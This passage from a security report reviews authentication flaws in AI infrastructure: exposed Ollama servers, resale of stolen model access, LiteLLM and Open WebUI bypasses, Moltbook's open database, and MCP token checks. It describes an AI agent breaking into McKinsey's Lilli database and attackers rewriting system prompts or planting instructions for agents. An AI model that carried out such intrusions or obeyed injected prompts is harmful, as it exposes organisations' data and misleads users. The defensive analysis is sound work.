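| SentinelLABS | Every host seen over 293 days | 175,108 | None reported |
| Marr, 2026 | Servers in a name-based sample that listed a model | Over 5,200 | 1,652 (31%) |

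Comparing the 31% with Cisco's figure doesn't support Marr's conclusion that the problem is growing, because the two rates have different denominators. Cisco divided by all the servers it found, about 80% of which had no model available. Marr counted only servers that listed a model, according to the version in The Hacker News (2026). Cisco reports that nearly every server with a model answered, so its rate would have been far higher than 31% if it had used Marr's denominator.

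The 31% of servers that answered a prompt is a good measure of how many a thief could use at that moment, but it understates how many lack authentication. A server that lists its models to a stranger has already served one unauthenticated request. If it then fails to answer a prompt, the cause may be something other than a login requirement, such as a timeout or a lack of memory.

*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that what its author describes as Cisco's Shodan query returned more than 25,000 hosts in April 2026, about 22 times Cisco's total. The author attributes some of the increase to better indexing by Shodan but argues that this cannot explain all of it. Most of the increase is probably not growth, because Censys had already found 21,100 hosts in the month of Cisco's study. Censys's figure of 10,600 is the best of these estimates of how many real servers are open at one time,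 although it is more than a year old and the honeypot filter behind it was rough.

### Stolen computing time and its resale

Karl and colleagues also ran deliberately vulnerable copies of the 18 programs for four weeks in 2021. They recorded 2,195 attacks, which compromised seven of the programs, some within hours. In the sample of compromised machines they examined, attackers had mostly installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Attackers can also make money from a model server by selling access to the model.

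Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe a business built on access to open servers. Automated scanners first look for model servers and tool servers that anyone can use. A second system then tests each server by trying placeholder keys, listing the models and judging the quality of the answers. An online marketplace sells access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. The tests came two to eight hours, on average, after public scanning activity, so a server left open for an afternoon may be tested before its operator closes the port.

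Cohen and Fogel, who work at the security company Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions in this investigation. According to the longer version of their report, that total covers several groups of attackers and comes from a single honeypot over 40 days. By late January 2026, 60% of the traffic belonged to a separate campaign looking for MCP servers. Their evidence for the resale business is that the testing system and the marketplace shared a block of network addresses. This is good evidence that the two are connected, but it does not show how much of the access on sale came from open servers.

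*Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs*, a report by the security company GreyNoise, records 91,403 sessions on the company's Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two network addresses produced 80,469 of them, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December. They tried more than 73 model endpoints with short, innocent prompts, most often the word "hi". GreyNoise believes a professional group was looking for misconfigured proxies that would give it access to commercial models. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug hunters probably ran a smaller campaign that tried to make servers connect to outside addresses.

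One of GreyNoise's two addresses is the one that Cohen and Fogel identify as the marketplace's testing system. The two reports therefore describe partly the same operation, and adding their session counts would exaggerate the number of attackers. Honeypots can show that someone is looking for open model servers and what they try first, but not how many real owners have lost money.

The interest in proxies makes commercial sense, because a server that passes requests to a leading commercial model is worth far more than one that runs only a small model. In Censys's scan, about 87% of the models running on open Ollama servers took up 10 gigabytes or less. Models of that size can write spam, but a buyer can run one on an ordinary computer and has little reason to pay for stolen access. Marr found 518 leading commercial models available through open servers, from companies including Anthropic,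 Google and OpenAI.

### Memory leaks on an open port

Marr points out that Ollama does not store messages, so a stranger who finds an open server cannot simply read other people's past conversations. A memory-disclosure flaw weakens this protection, because the server has to keep a prompt in memory while working on it, often near other prompts, settings and keys. If the program fails to check the size of an input, it may read past the end and return whatever is stored next to it.

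CVE-2026-7482 is a memory-disclosure flaw in Ollama. According to Borecraft, a guide for operators, version 0.17.1 fixes it by adding the missing bounds checks. The guide also lists CVE-2026-5757, a separate flaw in the part of Ollama that compresses models, and says it is unclear whether the same update helps with that one.

Who can exploit such a flaw depends largely on how the server's port is exposed. If the server listens only on localhost, an attacker must first find a way to send requests from that machine. A proxy that requires a login limits access to people with accounts. If the port is open to the internet, anyone can try, and the owner may have no record of who did. Users of a shared server also depend on its operator to restrict access, because their prompts could be in memory when an attacker sends the request.

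Operators should install the update, but it does not add a login or fix flaws that nobody has reported yet. The 2021 study suggests that many operators will not install it soon. Of the 4,221 open hosts that Karl and colleagues watched, only 101 changed to a newer version in four weeks.

Closing the port protects against both known and unknown flaws. An operator can bind the server to localhost, allow only the gateway's address through the firewall, or require a login at a proxy. Security scanners have become more likely to alert operators to an open server. In the 2022 study, one leading commercial scanner detected the missing checks in only five of the 18 programs, and another in only three. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports that by March 2026 the security company Tenable had added a test for unauthenticated Ollama servers and given the problem the maximum severity score of 10.

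Cisco also suggests moving a server off its default port. This makes the server slightly harder to find but does not replace a login. Censys found Ollama on seemingly random ports, suspected that the operators were trying to hide it, and could still send it prompts.

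## Application and gateway routes where the check is missing or fails

Even when the inference server's port is closed, users must still be able to reach the application and the gateway. Both normally have a login, so their failures are harder to notice than an open port. The front page shows a sign-in form, but another route on the same server may skip the access check, ignore its result, or confirm only that the caller has an account.

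### One route without the check

Aix-DB connects a language model to databases. All but one of its routes verify the caller's token. CERT Polska's *CVE-2026-8335* (2026), a notice from Poland's national computer emergency team, reports that anyone who can reach the remaining route can run any read-only database query and receive the results. Every release up to 1.2.4 has the flaw, and CERT Polska knew of no patch when it published the notice in June 2026.

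The route's name suggests that it processes the model's output, presumably a query the model wrote to answer a user's question. If so, the developers may have expected only their own application to call it. A stranger who calls it directly can write a harmful query without having to trick the model into writing one.

OSV's *CVE-2026-8335* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.1 out of 10. That score is for an attacker on the same or a neighbouring network, so it is too low for any copy of Aix-DB open to the internet. Without a patch, an operator can block the route at a proxy and give the application a database account that can read only the tables it needs.

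A shared check over the whole application, with a short list of exceptions such as the login page, would have covered this route too.

### A refusal that became an approval

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications one interface to many model providers and holds the API key for each. It can also forward tool calls to MCP servers. Before version 1.84.0, a token sent to its MCP routes could be either a LiteLLM key, which LiteLLM should check itself, or an access token for the MCP server, which LiteLLM should pass on.

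Corgea's *CVE-2026-59822 LiteLLM MCP Streamable HTTP auth bypass*, an analysis by a software security company, describes how LiteLLM handled a made-up token. LiteLLM first checked the token as one of its own keys and correctly rejected it. The code then assumed the token was meant for the tool server, created an empty authorisation record for the caller and let the request continue. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), an attacker without a valid key could use this flaw to list and call the configured tools and reach the services connected to them.

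This is a case of failing open, which usually means letting a request through when a check errors or cannot be completed. Here the check completed and returned a denial, but the code discarded it.

The code that read the empty record also apparently treated the absence of limits as permission. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by Wiz, the cloud security company that discovered the flaw, describes the record as having no restrictions. Under default deny, a caller with no recorded permissions can't do anything, so the empty record should have been harmless.

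The operator's settings may have limited that permission. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12773* covers a closely related LiteLLM flaw, in which refusals were mishandled in the same way but a caller could reach only the tool servers that the operator had opened to all keys. If the same limit applied here, a stranger could use every tool on those servers but not necessarily every tool behind the gateway.

Version 1.84.0 keeps the fallback but restricts it. LiteLLM now identifies the tool servers a request targets and confirms that each uses its own access tokens. It refuses the request if it cannot identify a server or if one of them uses another method. Where the fallback still applies, LiteLLM relies on the tool server to verify the token.

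In MITRE's *CVE-2026-59822*, the official record, a July 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no exploitation of the flaw. On 2 September, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). Wiz also saw what it considers exploitation on its honeypots. CISA's listing is stronger evidence than Wiz's report, because the example Wiz published is a request for a list of models, not tools, which would fit a general search for unprotected gateways equally well.

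Some gateways were open without any fault in the code. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* describes a Wiz scan from February 2026 in which 294 of 3,074 publicly reachable LiteLLM gateways (9.6%) accepted the default master key, including 191 that had no key set.

### A flaw inside the check

A key check has to process text from callers who have not yet been authenticated. In LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, the check looked up each key by inserting the caller's text directly into a database query, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026). This allows SQL injection, in which a caller supplies text that the database interprets as part of the command. LiteLLM adopted the standard fix in version 1.83.7, which sends the value separately so that the database treats it only as data.

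An attacker needed no valid key, because the query ran before LiteLLM decided whether to accept the caller. Dholakia and Jaffer, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say in their notice *Security Update* that the practical impact depends on the gateway's configuration and network exposure, the database's permissions and the data stored there. In a typical gateway, that data includes the keys issued to callers and the operator's keys for commercial models.

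Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the security company Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours and seven minutes after GitHub's global advisory database listed it. The requests went straight to the three tables that hold the most valuable secrets. The attacker also knew the spelling of LiteLLM's table names, which suggests they had read the source code or used a language model.

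Sysdig saw no use of stolen keys afterwards, and Clark explicitly does not call the episode a confirmed compromise, although headlines reported exploitation within 36 hours. Those 36 hours run from the advisory's listing in GitHub's global database. LiteLLM had published the advisory in its own code repository almost four days earlier, so the attempt came more than five days after the flaw first became public.

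Even five days is short for an operator who waits for the usual alerts. OSV dates the CVE record, the entry in the main public catalogue of flaws, to 8 May, 12 days after the first attempt. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reported on 11 May that CISA had added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws, which was also too late to prevent the first attacks.

Dholakia and Jaffer recommended version 1.83.10, which fixed the injection flaw. However, OSV lists that version among those with the token fallback flaw, which let the gateway accept made-up tokens on its MCP routes. Updating also does not cancel keys that an attacker has already copied, and LiteLLM by default accepts a key from any network address. Clark therefore advises operators to replace every key stored in a gateway that was reachable from the internet while it ran a vulnerable version.

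Both LiteLLM flaws were in shared code, so each affected many requests, but one release could fix it for all of them. Developers who write a separate check for every route have to find and fix each omission.

### A login with no permission check behind it

Open WebUI is a chat interface that organisations run on their own servers. It has accounts and groups, and administrators can restrict access to particular models or tools. Several advisories published in 2026 describe routes that checked only that the caller had an account.

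Open WebUI's main chat route checks whether the user owns the model, belongs to a permitted group or has received access another way. Corgea's *Open WebUI's responses passthrough endpoint lacks access control authorization*, which reproduces the project's advisory, describes a second route that reached the same model providers but required only a valid session. Any user could therefore run up costs on an expensive model that the administrator had reserved for others. The second route did not add the organisation's system prompts or documents to the request, so it did not directly expose them. OSV's *CVE-2026-44556* (2026) gives 0.9.0 as the first fixed version.

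Another flaw exposed the API keys that administrators can store in a tool's settings so that the tool can sign in to an outside service. Müller's *Broken Access Control in Open WebUI* showed that any ordinary member could read those settings, even for a tool that the member was not allowed to use. The request had to include the tool's identifier, but this was easy to guess from the tool's name. Reading the settings should have required an administrator's role, so the missing check was at the function level. A member who copied the key could use the outside service directly, bypassing any check in Open WebUI.

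The project's maintainer closed Müller's report on 11 February 2026, the day it arrived, arguing that administrators should not give tool permissions to people they do not trust. But the user in Müller's demonstration did not have those permissions. The maintainer accepted the report six weeks later, and the project published the advisory on 1 April. Version 0.8.11 has the fix.

Other advisories concern object-level checks. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2753* (2026) describes file routes that let any signed-in user list, read and delete every file on the platform. Tenable's *Open WebUI Multiple Vulnerabilities* describes document retrieval routes that let users read or overwrite other people's knowledge bases, although the main interface protected those knowledge bases.

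GitLab's *CVE-2026-70487* (August 2026) describes a flaw in Open WebUI, which lets a user define a temporary model inside a chat request and attach documents to it. The server did not check whether the user was allowed to read those documents. If Ana started her own conversation and attached the identifier of Ben's file, a check on the conversation would correctly pass, and the assistant's search tool would then give her the file's contents. The server has to check the user's access to every object that a request refers to, including those inside a model definition.

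A login may not establish that the caller belongs to the organisation. OSV's *CVE-2026-44567* describes an old version of Open WebUI in which new accounts needed an administrator's approval to use the web application, but the API did not enforce this requirement. Where sign-up was open, anyone could register and send requests to the API.

The Open WebUI advisories show that an application can have a detailed permission system and still fail to apply it on some routes. The number of advisories does not show that Open WebUI is less secure than its competitors, because it is very popular, which attracts researchers, and the approval flaw, though recorded in 2026, affected only versions before 0.1.124.

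### A public key and no row rules

Some applications let the browser query the database over the web through a hosted service such as Supabase, with no server of their own in between. The page contains a key that every visitor can read, which is safe by design because the key identifies only the project. Row-level security protects the data through database rules that determine which rows each caller may read or change.

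Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, used Supabase without those rules. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the public key gave anyone read and write access to the whole production database. The database held 1.5 million tokens that let a stranger post as any agent, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. Some messages contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all the code.

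Wiz confirmed its read access by retrieving a small sample of tokens, and its write access by changing the title and text of a live post. Agents read these posts, so an attacker could have placed instructions for thousands of agents in posts that appeared to come from accounts they already followed.

Wiz contacted the maintainer on the evening of 31 January 2026, and the last of four rounds of fixes was in place a little over three hours later. The first two rounds protected the tables that Wiz had reported, but strangers could still edit posts. The third round stopped this, but Wiz then found more open tables, one of which held 29,631 email addresses. The maintainer had to find and close each table because tables without rules were open by default. Under default deny, an overlooked table would have caused an error in the application but no leak.

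### McKinsey's Lilli

McKinsey's internal assistant, Lilli, reportedly had several of these faults at once. More than 43,000 employees can use it to chat, analyse documents and search the firm's research. The main source is *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* by CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing. CodeWall's AI agent attacked Lilli without credentials on 28 February 2026.

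The agent first found Lilli's public API documentation, which described more than 200 routes, 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 saved users' search queries in a database. The application handled the search text safely, but it inserted the field names, which the caller also controlled, directly into the database command. This created an injection flaw of the same general kind as LiteLLM's. Detailed error messages helped the agent work out how the command was built.

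CodeWall says that within two hours the agent could read and write the entire production database. The agent also used a missing object-level check to read individual employees' search histories.

A login on the search route would have limited access to people with McKinsey accounts, and the server could have recorded which account sent each request, but the injection flaw would have remained. Twenty-two of Lilli's slightly more than 200 routes were open. That is nearly 11%, far above the 1% chance of omission used in the earlier example of a system with many routes. Lilli is only one system, though, and some of the 22 routes may have been open for good reason.

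CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. The firm's security chief replied on 2 March and asked for detailed evidence. By CodeWall's account, McKinsey closed all the unauthenticated routes the same day, took a development environment offline and removed the documentation from public view. CodeWall published its post on 9 March.

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) followed on 11 March. It confirms there was a vulnerability and says McKinsey fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

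### What CodeWall could reach and what it showed

CodeWall's figures are large, but most describe what was in the systems the agent reached. CodeWall seldom says in the post how much of it the agent retrieved.

| Material | CodeWall's figure | What CodeWall reports the agent doing |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 46.5 million | Reaching the database that held them, with no count of messages read |
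| Files | 728,000 | Finding sensitive file names and download addresses, with no count of files opened |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Retrieving at least one real employee identifier |
| Search histories | None given | Reading those of individual employees |
| System prompts and model settings | 95 configurations | Finding them, with no report of changing any |

*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, a commentary by a writer with no inside knowledge of the case, considers the vulnerability credible but the claimed scope unproven. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, so its totals could be counts of database rows. The commentary also questions the two-hour timeline because extracting data through this kind of flaw is usually slow, though the detailed error messages may have sped it up.

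CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack, a technology news site, that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before agreeing on a publication date. If so, CodeWall is unlikely to have invented the whole account, but McKinsey did not necessarily confirm every figure. CodeWall also has a commercial interest in making the result look impressive, and McKinsey has a commercial interest in reassuring readers.

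The two companies' statements are compatible. McKinsey's denial covers client data but does not mention employees' search histories, account details or system prompts. CodeWall could have read some of these without accessing any client data. Finding "no evidence" of access also does not prove that there was none, because the finding depends on what the logs recorded.

Later reports have blurred these differences. OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026), an AI-generated summary, presents CodeWall's totals as data that the agent accessed. It also states that no client data was compromised, although McKinsey reported only a lack of evidence. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* instead attributes each claim to the company that made it. A report by ig.technology says McKinsey also said that the underlying files were stored separately and never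 at risk, but McKinsey's published statement does not include this.

Whether CodeWall had permission for the test is also disputed. Price argues that McKinsey's public disclosure policy amounted to explicit authorisation. According to the commentary, however, such a policy is not blanket permission to explore a production database, and nobody has confirmed whether McKinsey's policy covered Lilli.

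### Changing a system prompt without a code release

CodeWall reported that its agent could write to the database that held Lilli's system prompts. An application with this design fetches the stored prompt whenever a conversation starts. If an attacker edits the prompt, the assistant's behaviour changes from the next conversation, or as soon as the application refreshes its cached copy.

Because the application's code and the model's weights stay the same, the company does not apply its usual release controls, such as code review, tests and a deployment record.

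Suppose an attacker edits the prompt behind Ana's assistant so that the assistant sends anyone who asks about leave to a fake sign-in page. Ana signs in and every server correctly checks her permissions, but she still receives harmful advice from a tool she trusts. CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have changed the financial advice consultants received or removed Lilli's safety instructions.

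A changed system prompt cannot give anyone new permissions if the servers enforce permissions. It could still lead the model to misuse Ben's wide access, as the text hidden in the job application did. It would probably succeed more often than that text because models give system prompts extra weight.

CodeWall says that a modified prompt leaves no log trail. The commentary calls this too absolute, because a database can record every change and a company can keep earlier versions of its prompts. CodeWall does not say what McKinsey's systems logged.

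A missing authorisation check can let an attacker rewrite a prompt without an injection flaw. CVELogic's *Open WebUI missing authorization check at the model update function* (2026) describes a route that lacked an object-level check, so a user with an ordinary account could edit another user's model configuration, even a private one. These configurations can include a system prompt, so the user could change how someone else's assistant behaved.

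Narrower database permissions would reduce the risk. Lilli's search route had to save search queries, but it had no obvious need to edit prompts. If the route's database account had been able to write only to the search table, the injection flaw would not have let an attacker rewrite the assistant's instructions. A company can also keep an approved copy of each prompt elsewhere and check the stored version against it before use.

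### Whether these are AI flaws

Many security specialists see little that is new in these cases. The commentary on Lilli calls that case "a conventional application security failure", and Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports platform Dream11, told The Stack much the same. The official classifications support this view. CERT Polska files the Aix-DB flaw under "Missing Authentication for Critical Function", a standard category that isn't specific to language models. SQL injection is older still, and its remedy is well known.

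Protecting stored settings against unauthorised changes is an established practice that companies can extend to prompts. Rai also argues that the ability to rewrite Lilli's prompts created a kind of risk that traditional security frameworks have no category for, but this overstates how new the risk is. An attacker who edits the stored rules of a bank's fraud detection system likewise changes its behaviour without touching the code. Prompts do pose some difficulties of their own, since a harmful edit to ordinary prose can look innocent and a prompt's effect on a model is hard to test.

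The argument that the stakes are higher is stronger for gateways. Wiz says a single LiteLLM server can hold keys for every model provider it uses, run with permissions in the company's cloud account and connect to internal tools. Clark compares stealing its database to compromising a cloud account. Other systems, such as password managers, also concentrate credentials, but companies generally know that those are sensitive. Clark says development teams often set up an AI gateway without a security review.

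A gateway also handles the model's replies. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports a chain of three flaws that could let a user with ordinary privileges become an administrator and run code on the gateway. It also shows that a compromised gateway could insert tool calls into the replies it passed to agents such as Claude Code. The agent receives such a call as if the model had written it, so using a model that never follows injected instructions would not prevent the attack.

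Features built for language models can also introduce ordinary access-control mistakes. LiteLLM's fallback existed because one header had to carry credentials for both a gateway and the tool servers behind it. Open WebUI's document leak came from a feature that let users define a model within a request. Developers can prevent both problems with familiar checks if they recognise that the new features need them.

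The OECD classes Lilli as an AI incident for a different reason, namely that an AI agent carried out the attack. Price told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model usage. If that is typical, an attacker can afford to search many companies' documentation for routes that don't require a login, and is more likely to find an obscure one.

For an operator deciding what to fix first, the label matters less than what a route gives access to. The Open WebUI route that skipped model permissions mainly exposed the organisation to unexpected bills and overloaded models. The LiteLLM fallback could let a stranger use every service connected to an exposed tool server.

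## How a tool server is meant to verify its callers

Where LiteLLM still uses its repaired fallback, it forwards the token unchecked and relies on the tool server to check it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes this check. How much a tool server has to verify depends first on whether it runs on the user's own machine or on a network.

### Local and remote tool servers

An AI application usually starts a local tool server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, an arrangement that MCP calls stdio. No network port is open, so the application is the server's only caller. Smithery, which runs a directory of tool servers, gives the example of GitHub's tool server on a desktop computer. The application puts the user's GitHub token into the server's environment (its start-up settings), and the server uses the token to sign in to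 GitHub. The server does not use the token to verify the application. The MCP specification therefore advises against using its authorisation flow over stdio.

A remote tool server accepts web requests from many clients. Anyone who can reach its address can send it a tool call, so it needs to establish who is calling.

If a server on the user's machine accepts requests over HTTP, the web's request protocol, other programs on the machine can reach it. A hostile web page can also reach it through DNS rebinding, in which a site points its own domain name at the user's machine so that the browser treats the local server as part of the site. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers that use HTTP to check the Origin header, in which a browser names the site behind a request. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) also recommends that local servers listen only on localhost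 and that all servers authenticate every connection. The Origin check can stop a web page, but it doesn't identify the caller, because a program other than a browser can omit the header or put anything in it. For local servers that use HTTP, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* suggests requiring a token or using a restricted channel between programs on the same machine.

### Five revisions of the specification

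The first revision of the Model Context Protocol, described in its *Overview* (2024), left authentication and authorisation out of the core specification. Clients and servers could agree on their own methods, so a client built for one protected server might not work with another.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added a framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. The revision required servers to refuse invalid or expired tokens, but not to check that a token was meant for them. In its main example, the tool server also signed users in and issued the tokens.

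Since the June 2025 revision, tool servers no longer issue tokens or handle sign-in. An authorisation server does both, and the tool server only has to verify the tokens. A company can therefore use one sign-in service for all its tool servers. Aaron Parecki, a co-author of the OAuth 2.1 draft, counts this separation among the revision's key updates (Parecki, 2025).

When tool servers share a sign-in service, they all trust tokens from the same issuer, so one server could accept a token issued for another. The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol addressed this by requiring each server to check a token's audience, the field that names the server it was issued for. Clients had to name the intended server when they requested a token. According to the revision's list of changes, the purpose was to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens.

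The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol recommended that clients identify themselves to an authorisation server with client metadata documents, which a client's developer publishes on the web. The proposal behind this change also made the older method, dynamic registration, optional rather than recommended.

The revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated dynamic registration and tightened the checks that clients make during sign-in. It also removed sessions, so a server can no longer rely on one when a request arrives.

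### Why authorisation is still optional

Every revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification from March 2025 to the final text of July 2026 contains the sentence "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". The draft of the next revision still contained it at the end of October 2026, and the project's list of changes since July includes nothing that would make authorisation compulsory.

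Authorisation is optional for good reasons. Local servers that use stdio don't need OAuth, and some remote servers have nothing to protect. Alpic, a company that sells tools for building MCP applications, notes in *The July 2026 MCP release changes how AI assistants sign users into MCP apps* that an anonymous call works for looking up a train timetable but not for showing someone their own orders. Compulsory authorisation would also create a lot of work. The Model Context Protocol project reported in its July announcement that implementers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. The developer of a free timetable tool would have to do that work and then ask users to sign in for no benefit.

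The main counterargument is that developers take "optional" as advice. Latenode, a company that sells automation software, argues that the word describes the minimum needed to connect a client and a server in a trusted local setting, and was never a safety decision for servers open to untrusted clients. It warns that teams that skip authentication will learn this later from their security staff. This reading is sensible as advice but generous to the specification, which does not limit "optional" to local servers. The specification says only that remote servers "should" authenticate connections, so a remote server that never requires a token ignores a recommendation but does not break any requirement to authenticate its callers.

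The stronger argument for mandatory authentication is based on default deny, the principle that access is refused unless explicitly allowed. When a remote server has no login, neither a client nor a reviewer can tell whether the operator meant it to be public or forgot to protect it. The specification could require a token on every remote server unless its operator explicitly declares it public. A public timetable server could then stay open, and a forgotten login would show up as an error. Developers would still have to follow the rule, and the next section covers how many live servers authenticate their callers at all.

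### From a refusal to a token

Suppose Ana's assistant connects for the first time to a remote leave server that supports Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorisation. The MCP specification sets out these steps.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with status 401 and gives the address of a metadata document. It should also list the scopes, or named permissions, that the request needs.
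2. The client fetches the document, which names one or more authorisation servers. It chooses one and fetches that server's own metadata, which includes the addresses for signing in and obtaining tokens. The client records the authorisation server's identifier, known as the issuer.
3. The client obtains a client ID, which tells the authorisation server which application is asking.
4. The client generates a random secret and opens the sign-in page in Ana's browser. The request includes a hash of the secret, the scopes, and the identifier of the leave server. Ana signs in and approves the access.
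5. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code and, usually, its own identifier. If the identifier differs from the one the client recorded, the client must stop.
6. The client sends the code and the secret to the authorisation server, names the leave server again, and receives an access token.
7. The client repeats its original request with the token in a header. It sends the token with every later request too, and never puts it in a web address.

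Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* ranks four ways for a client to obtain its ID. The client should first use an ID arranged in advance with the authorisation server, which suits Ana's employer because the company runs both the assistant and the sign-in service. If it has no such ID, the client should use a metadata document. Its ID is then a web address where the authorisation server finds the client's details and the addresses to which the server may return users. Dynamic registration, in which the client registers itself when it connects, comes third, and asking the user to type in the details comes last.

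A metadata document lets an authorisation server accept only applications from domains it trusts. It works less well for desktop programs, which often receive the code at a localhost address. The document proves who controls the domain, but not which program on Ana's machine is listening at that address. A malicious program could give a well-known application's ID, and Ana would see that application's name on the consent page. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* therefore requires the page to show the host name that will receive the code, and recommends an extra warning when it is localhost.

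The discovery step adds a risk, because the client follows addresses supplied by a server it has no reason to trust yet. A malicious tool server could supply an address inside the company's network, so a client that runs on a company server, as Ana's does, should refuse to fetch private addresses during discovery.

### PKCE and the issuer check

The secret in the flow belongs to a method called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It protects the temporary code, which passes through the browser, where another program might intercept it. When the client opens the sign-in page, it sends only

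*challenge = SHA-256(verifier)*

where the verifier is the random secret and SHA-256 is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The client reveals the verifier only when it exchanges the code for a token. The authorisation server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it received earlier. Someone who has seen both the challenge and the code still cannot work out the verifier, so the stolen code is useless.

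PKCE proves that the same client began and finished the flow, but not which client it was. MCP clients must use PKCE, and they must refuse to continue if the authorisation server's metadata does not list support for it.

PKCE also fails to prevent a mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one authorisation server gets the client to send it a code issued by another, legitimate server. The client sends the verifier with the code, so the attacker has everything needed to obtain a token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project considers this attack more prevalent in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers.

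The July 2026 revision requires the client to compare the identifier returned with the code against the one it recorded. However, authorisation servers are only advised, not required, to send the identifier. If an honest authorisation server neither sends it nor advertises that it will, the client continues without this protection. The project expects to make the identifier compulsory in a later revision.

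### What the server verifies

All of this happens before the tool server receives a token. When a request with a token arrives, the tool server has to make five checks:

- The signature shows that the authorisation server issued the token and that nobody has altered it.
- The expiry time has not passed.
- The issuer is an authorisation server that this tool server trusts.
- The audience names this tool server.
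- The scope covers the requested operation.

Some tokens are random strings with no readable fields or signature, so the tool server has to check them with the authorisation server. The tool server returns a 401 if a token's signature, expiry, issuer or audience is invalid. If only the scope is insufficient, it should return a 403 and list the scopes the operation needs, so the client can ask Ana to grant the missing ones.

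The audience check is the easiest to leave out, because everything works without it until somebody misuses a token. Suppose Ana's employer runs a leave server and a travel server. Both trust the company's authorisation server and use a scope called "records:read". Somebody then presents Ana's leave-server token to the travel server.

| Check | Ana's token | At the leave server | At the travel server |
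|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Pass | Pass |
| Expiry | 10:00 | Pass | Pass |
| Issuer | The company's authorisation server | Pass | Pass |
| Audience | The leave server | Pass | Fail |
| Scope | records:read | Pass | Pass |

Although the token is genuine, the travel server must refuse it with a 401. Without the audience check, anyone who obtained the token from the leave server, such as an attacker who had broken in or an employee who found it in the logs, could read Ana's travel bookings until ten o'clock. Encrypting the connection would not help, because the leave server received the token legitimately.

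The check works only if the authorisation server puts the right audience into the token. Clients must name the intended server in every token request, but some authorisation servers do not support this and may ignore the name. The tool server must then reject the token unless it can confirm in some other way that it is the intended recipient. If an operator switches off the check because the authorisation server leaves out the audience, the tool server could accept tokens meant for other services.

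The audience also has to be specific enough to identify one server. If the leave and travel servers share a host name and differ only in the path, an audience that gives just the host name matches both. Under the specification, clients should use the most specific identifier they can, which may include the path.

### What a valid token leaves open

Even when a token passes all five checks, Ana may not be allowed to read a particular leave record. The "records:read" scope permits reading but does not specify whose records. The MCP project's security guidance lists relying on a token's scopes without further authorisation logic on the server as a common mistake. The leave server still needs an object-level check that Ana may read the requested record, and it should take her identity from the verified token, never from an argument that the model wrote.

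Broad scopes make a stolen token more damaging, and clients can end up requesting them by default. If the server's first refusal does not list any scopes, the client requests every scope in the server's metadata document. If a developer has published the full list there, including the administrative scopes, ordinary clients will then request administrative access. The guidance recommends starting with a small set of low-risk scopes and requesting more when the user first attempts something that needs them. Because this means more consent pages for the user, the guidance also lets a server request related scopes together.

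### Why a server must not pass a token on

The leave server may need to call another service, such as the personnel system's own API. MCP forbids the easiest way to do this, which is to forward the token that came with Ana's request (known as token passthrough).

The ban follows from the audience rule. If Ana's token names the leave server, the personnel system should refuse it when the leave server forwards it. If the client supplies a token that names the personnel system, the leave server should refuse it. Forwarding therefore works only if one of the two skips its audience check. LiteLLM's fallback is arguably an example of the second case, since the gateway accepts tokens meant for the servers behind it and forwards them.

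The MCP project's guidance also gives several practical reasons. A client with a token that works directly on the personnel system can bypass the leave server's limits on the number and kind of requests. The leave server may be unable to read such a token, and so unable to tell its callers apart. The personnel system's logs may also attribute the request to the wrong program. Investigators would then struggle to reconstruct an incident. Someone with a stolen token could also use the leave server as a relay to extract data.

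According to the guidance, even a server that only relays requests should not forward tokens. It may need its own security controls later, and these are easier to add if its tokens were separate from the start.

The leave server calls the personnel system with a second token instead of forwarding Ana's. Acting as an OAuth client, it obtains this token from the authorisation server that the personnel system trusts. Each service then receives a token that names it as the audience. A later section covers whether the second token carries Ana's permissions or the leave server's own.

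A second token can create a confused-deputy problem if the tool server manages consent badly. Suppose a tool server connects many AI applications to an outside calendar service and uses the same fixed client ID for all of them. After Ana approves access for one application, the calendar service may record her approval and skip its consent page next time. A malicious application registered with the same tool server could then exploit that approval. The tool server must therefore ask Ana to approve each application by name before sending her to the calendar service.

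### Separate checks for separate requests

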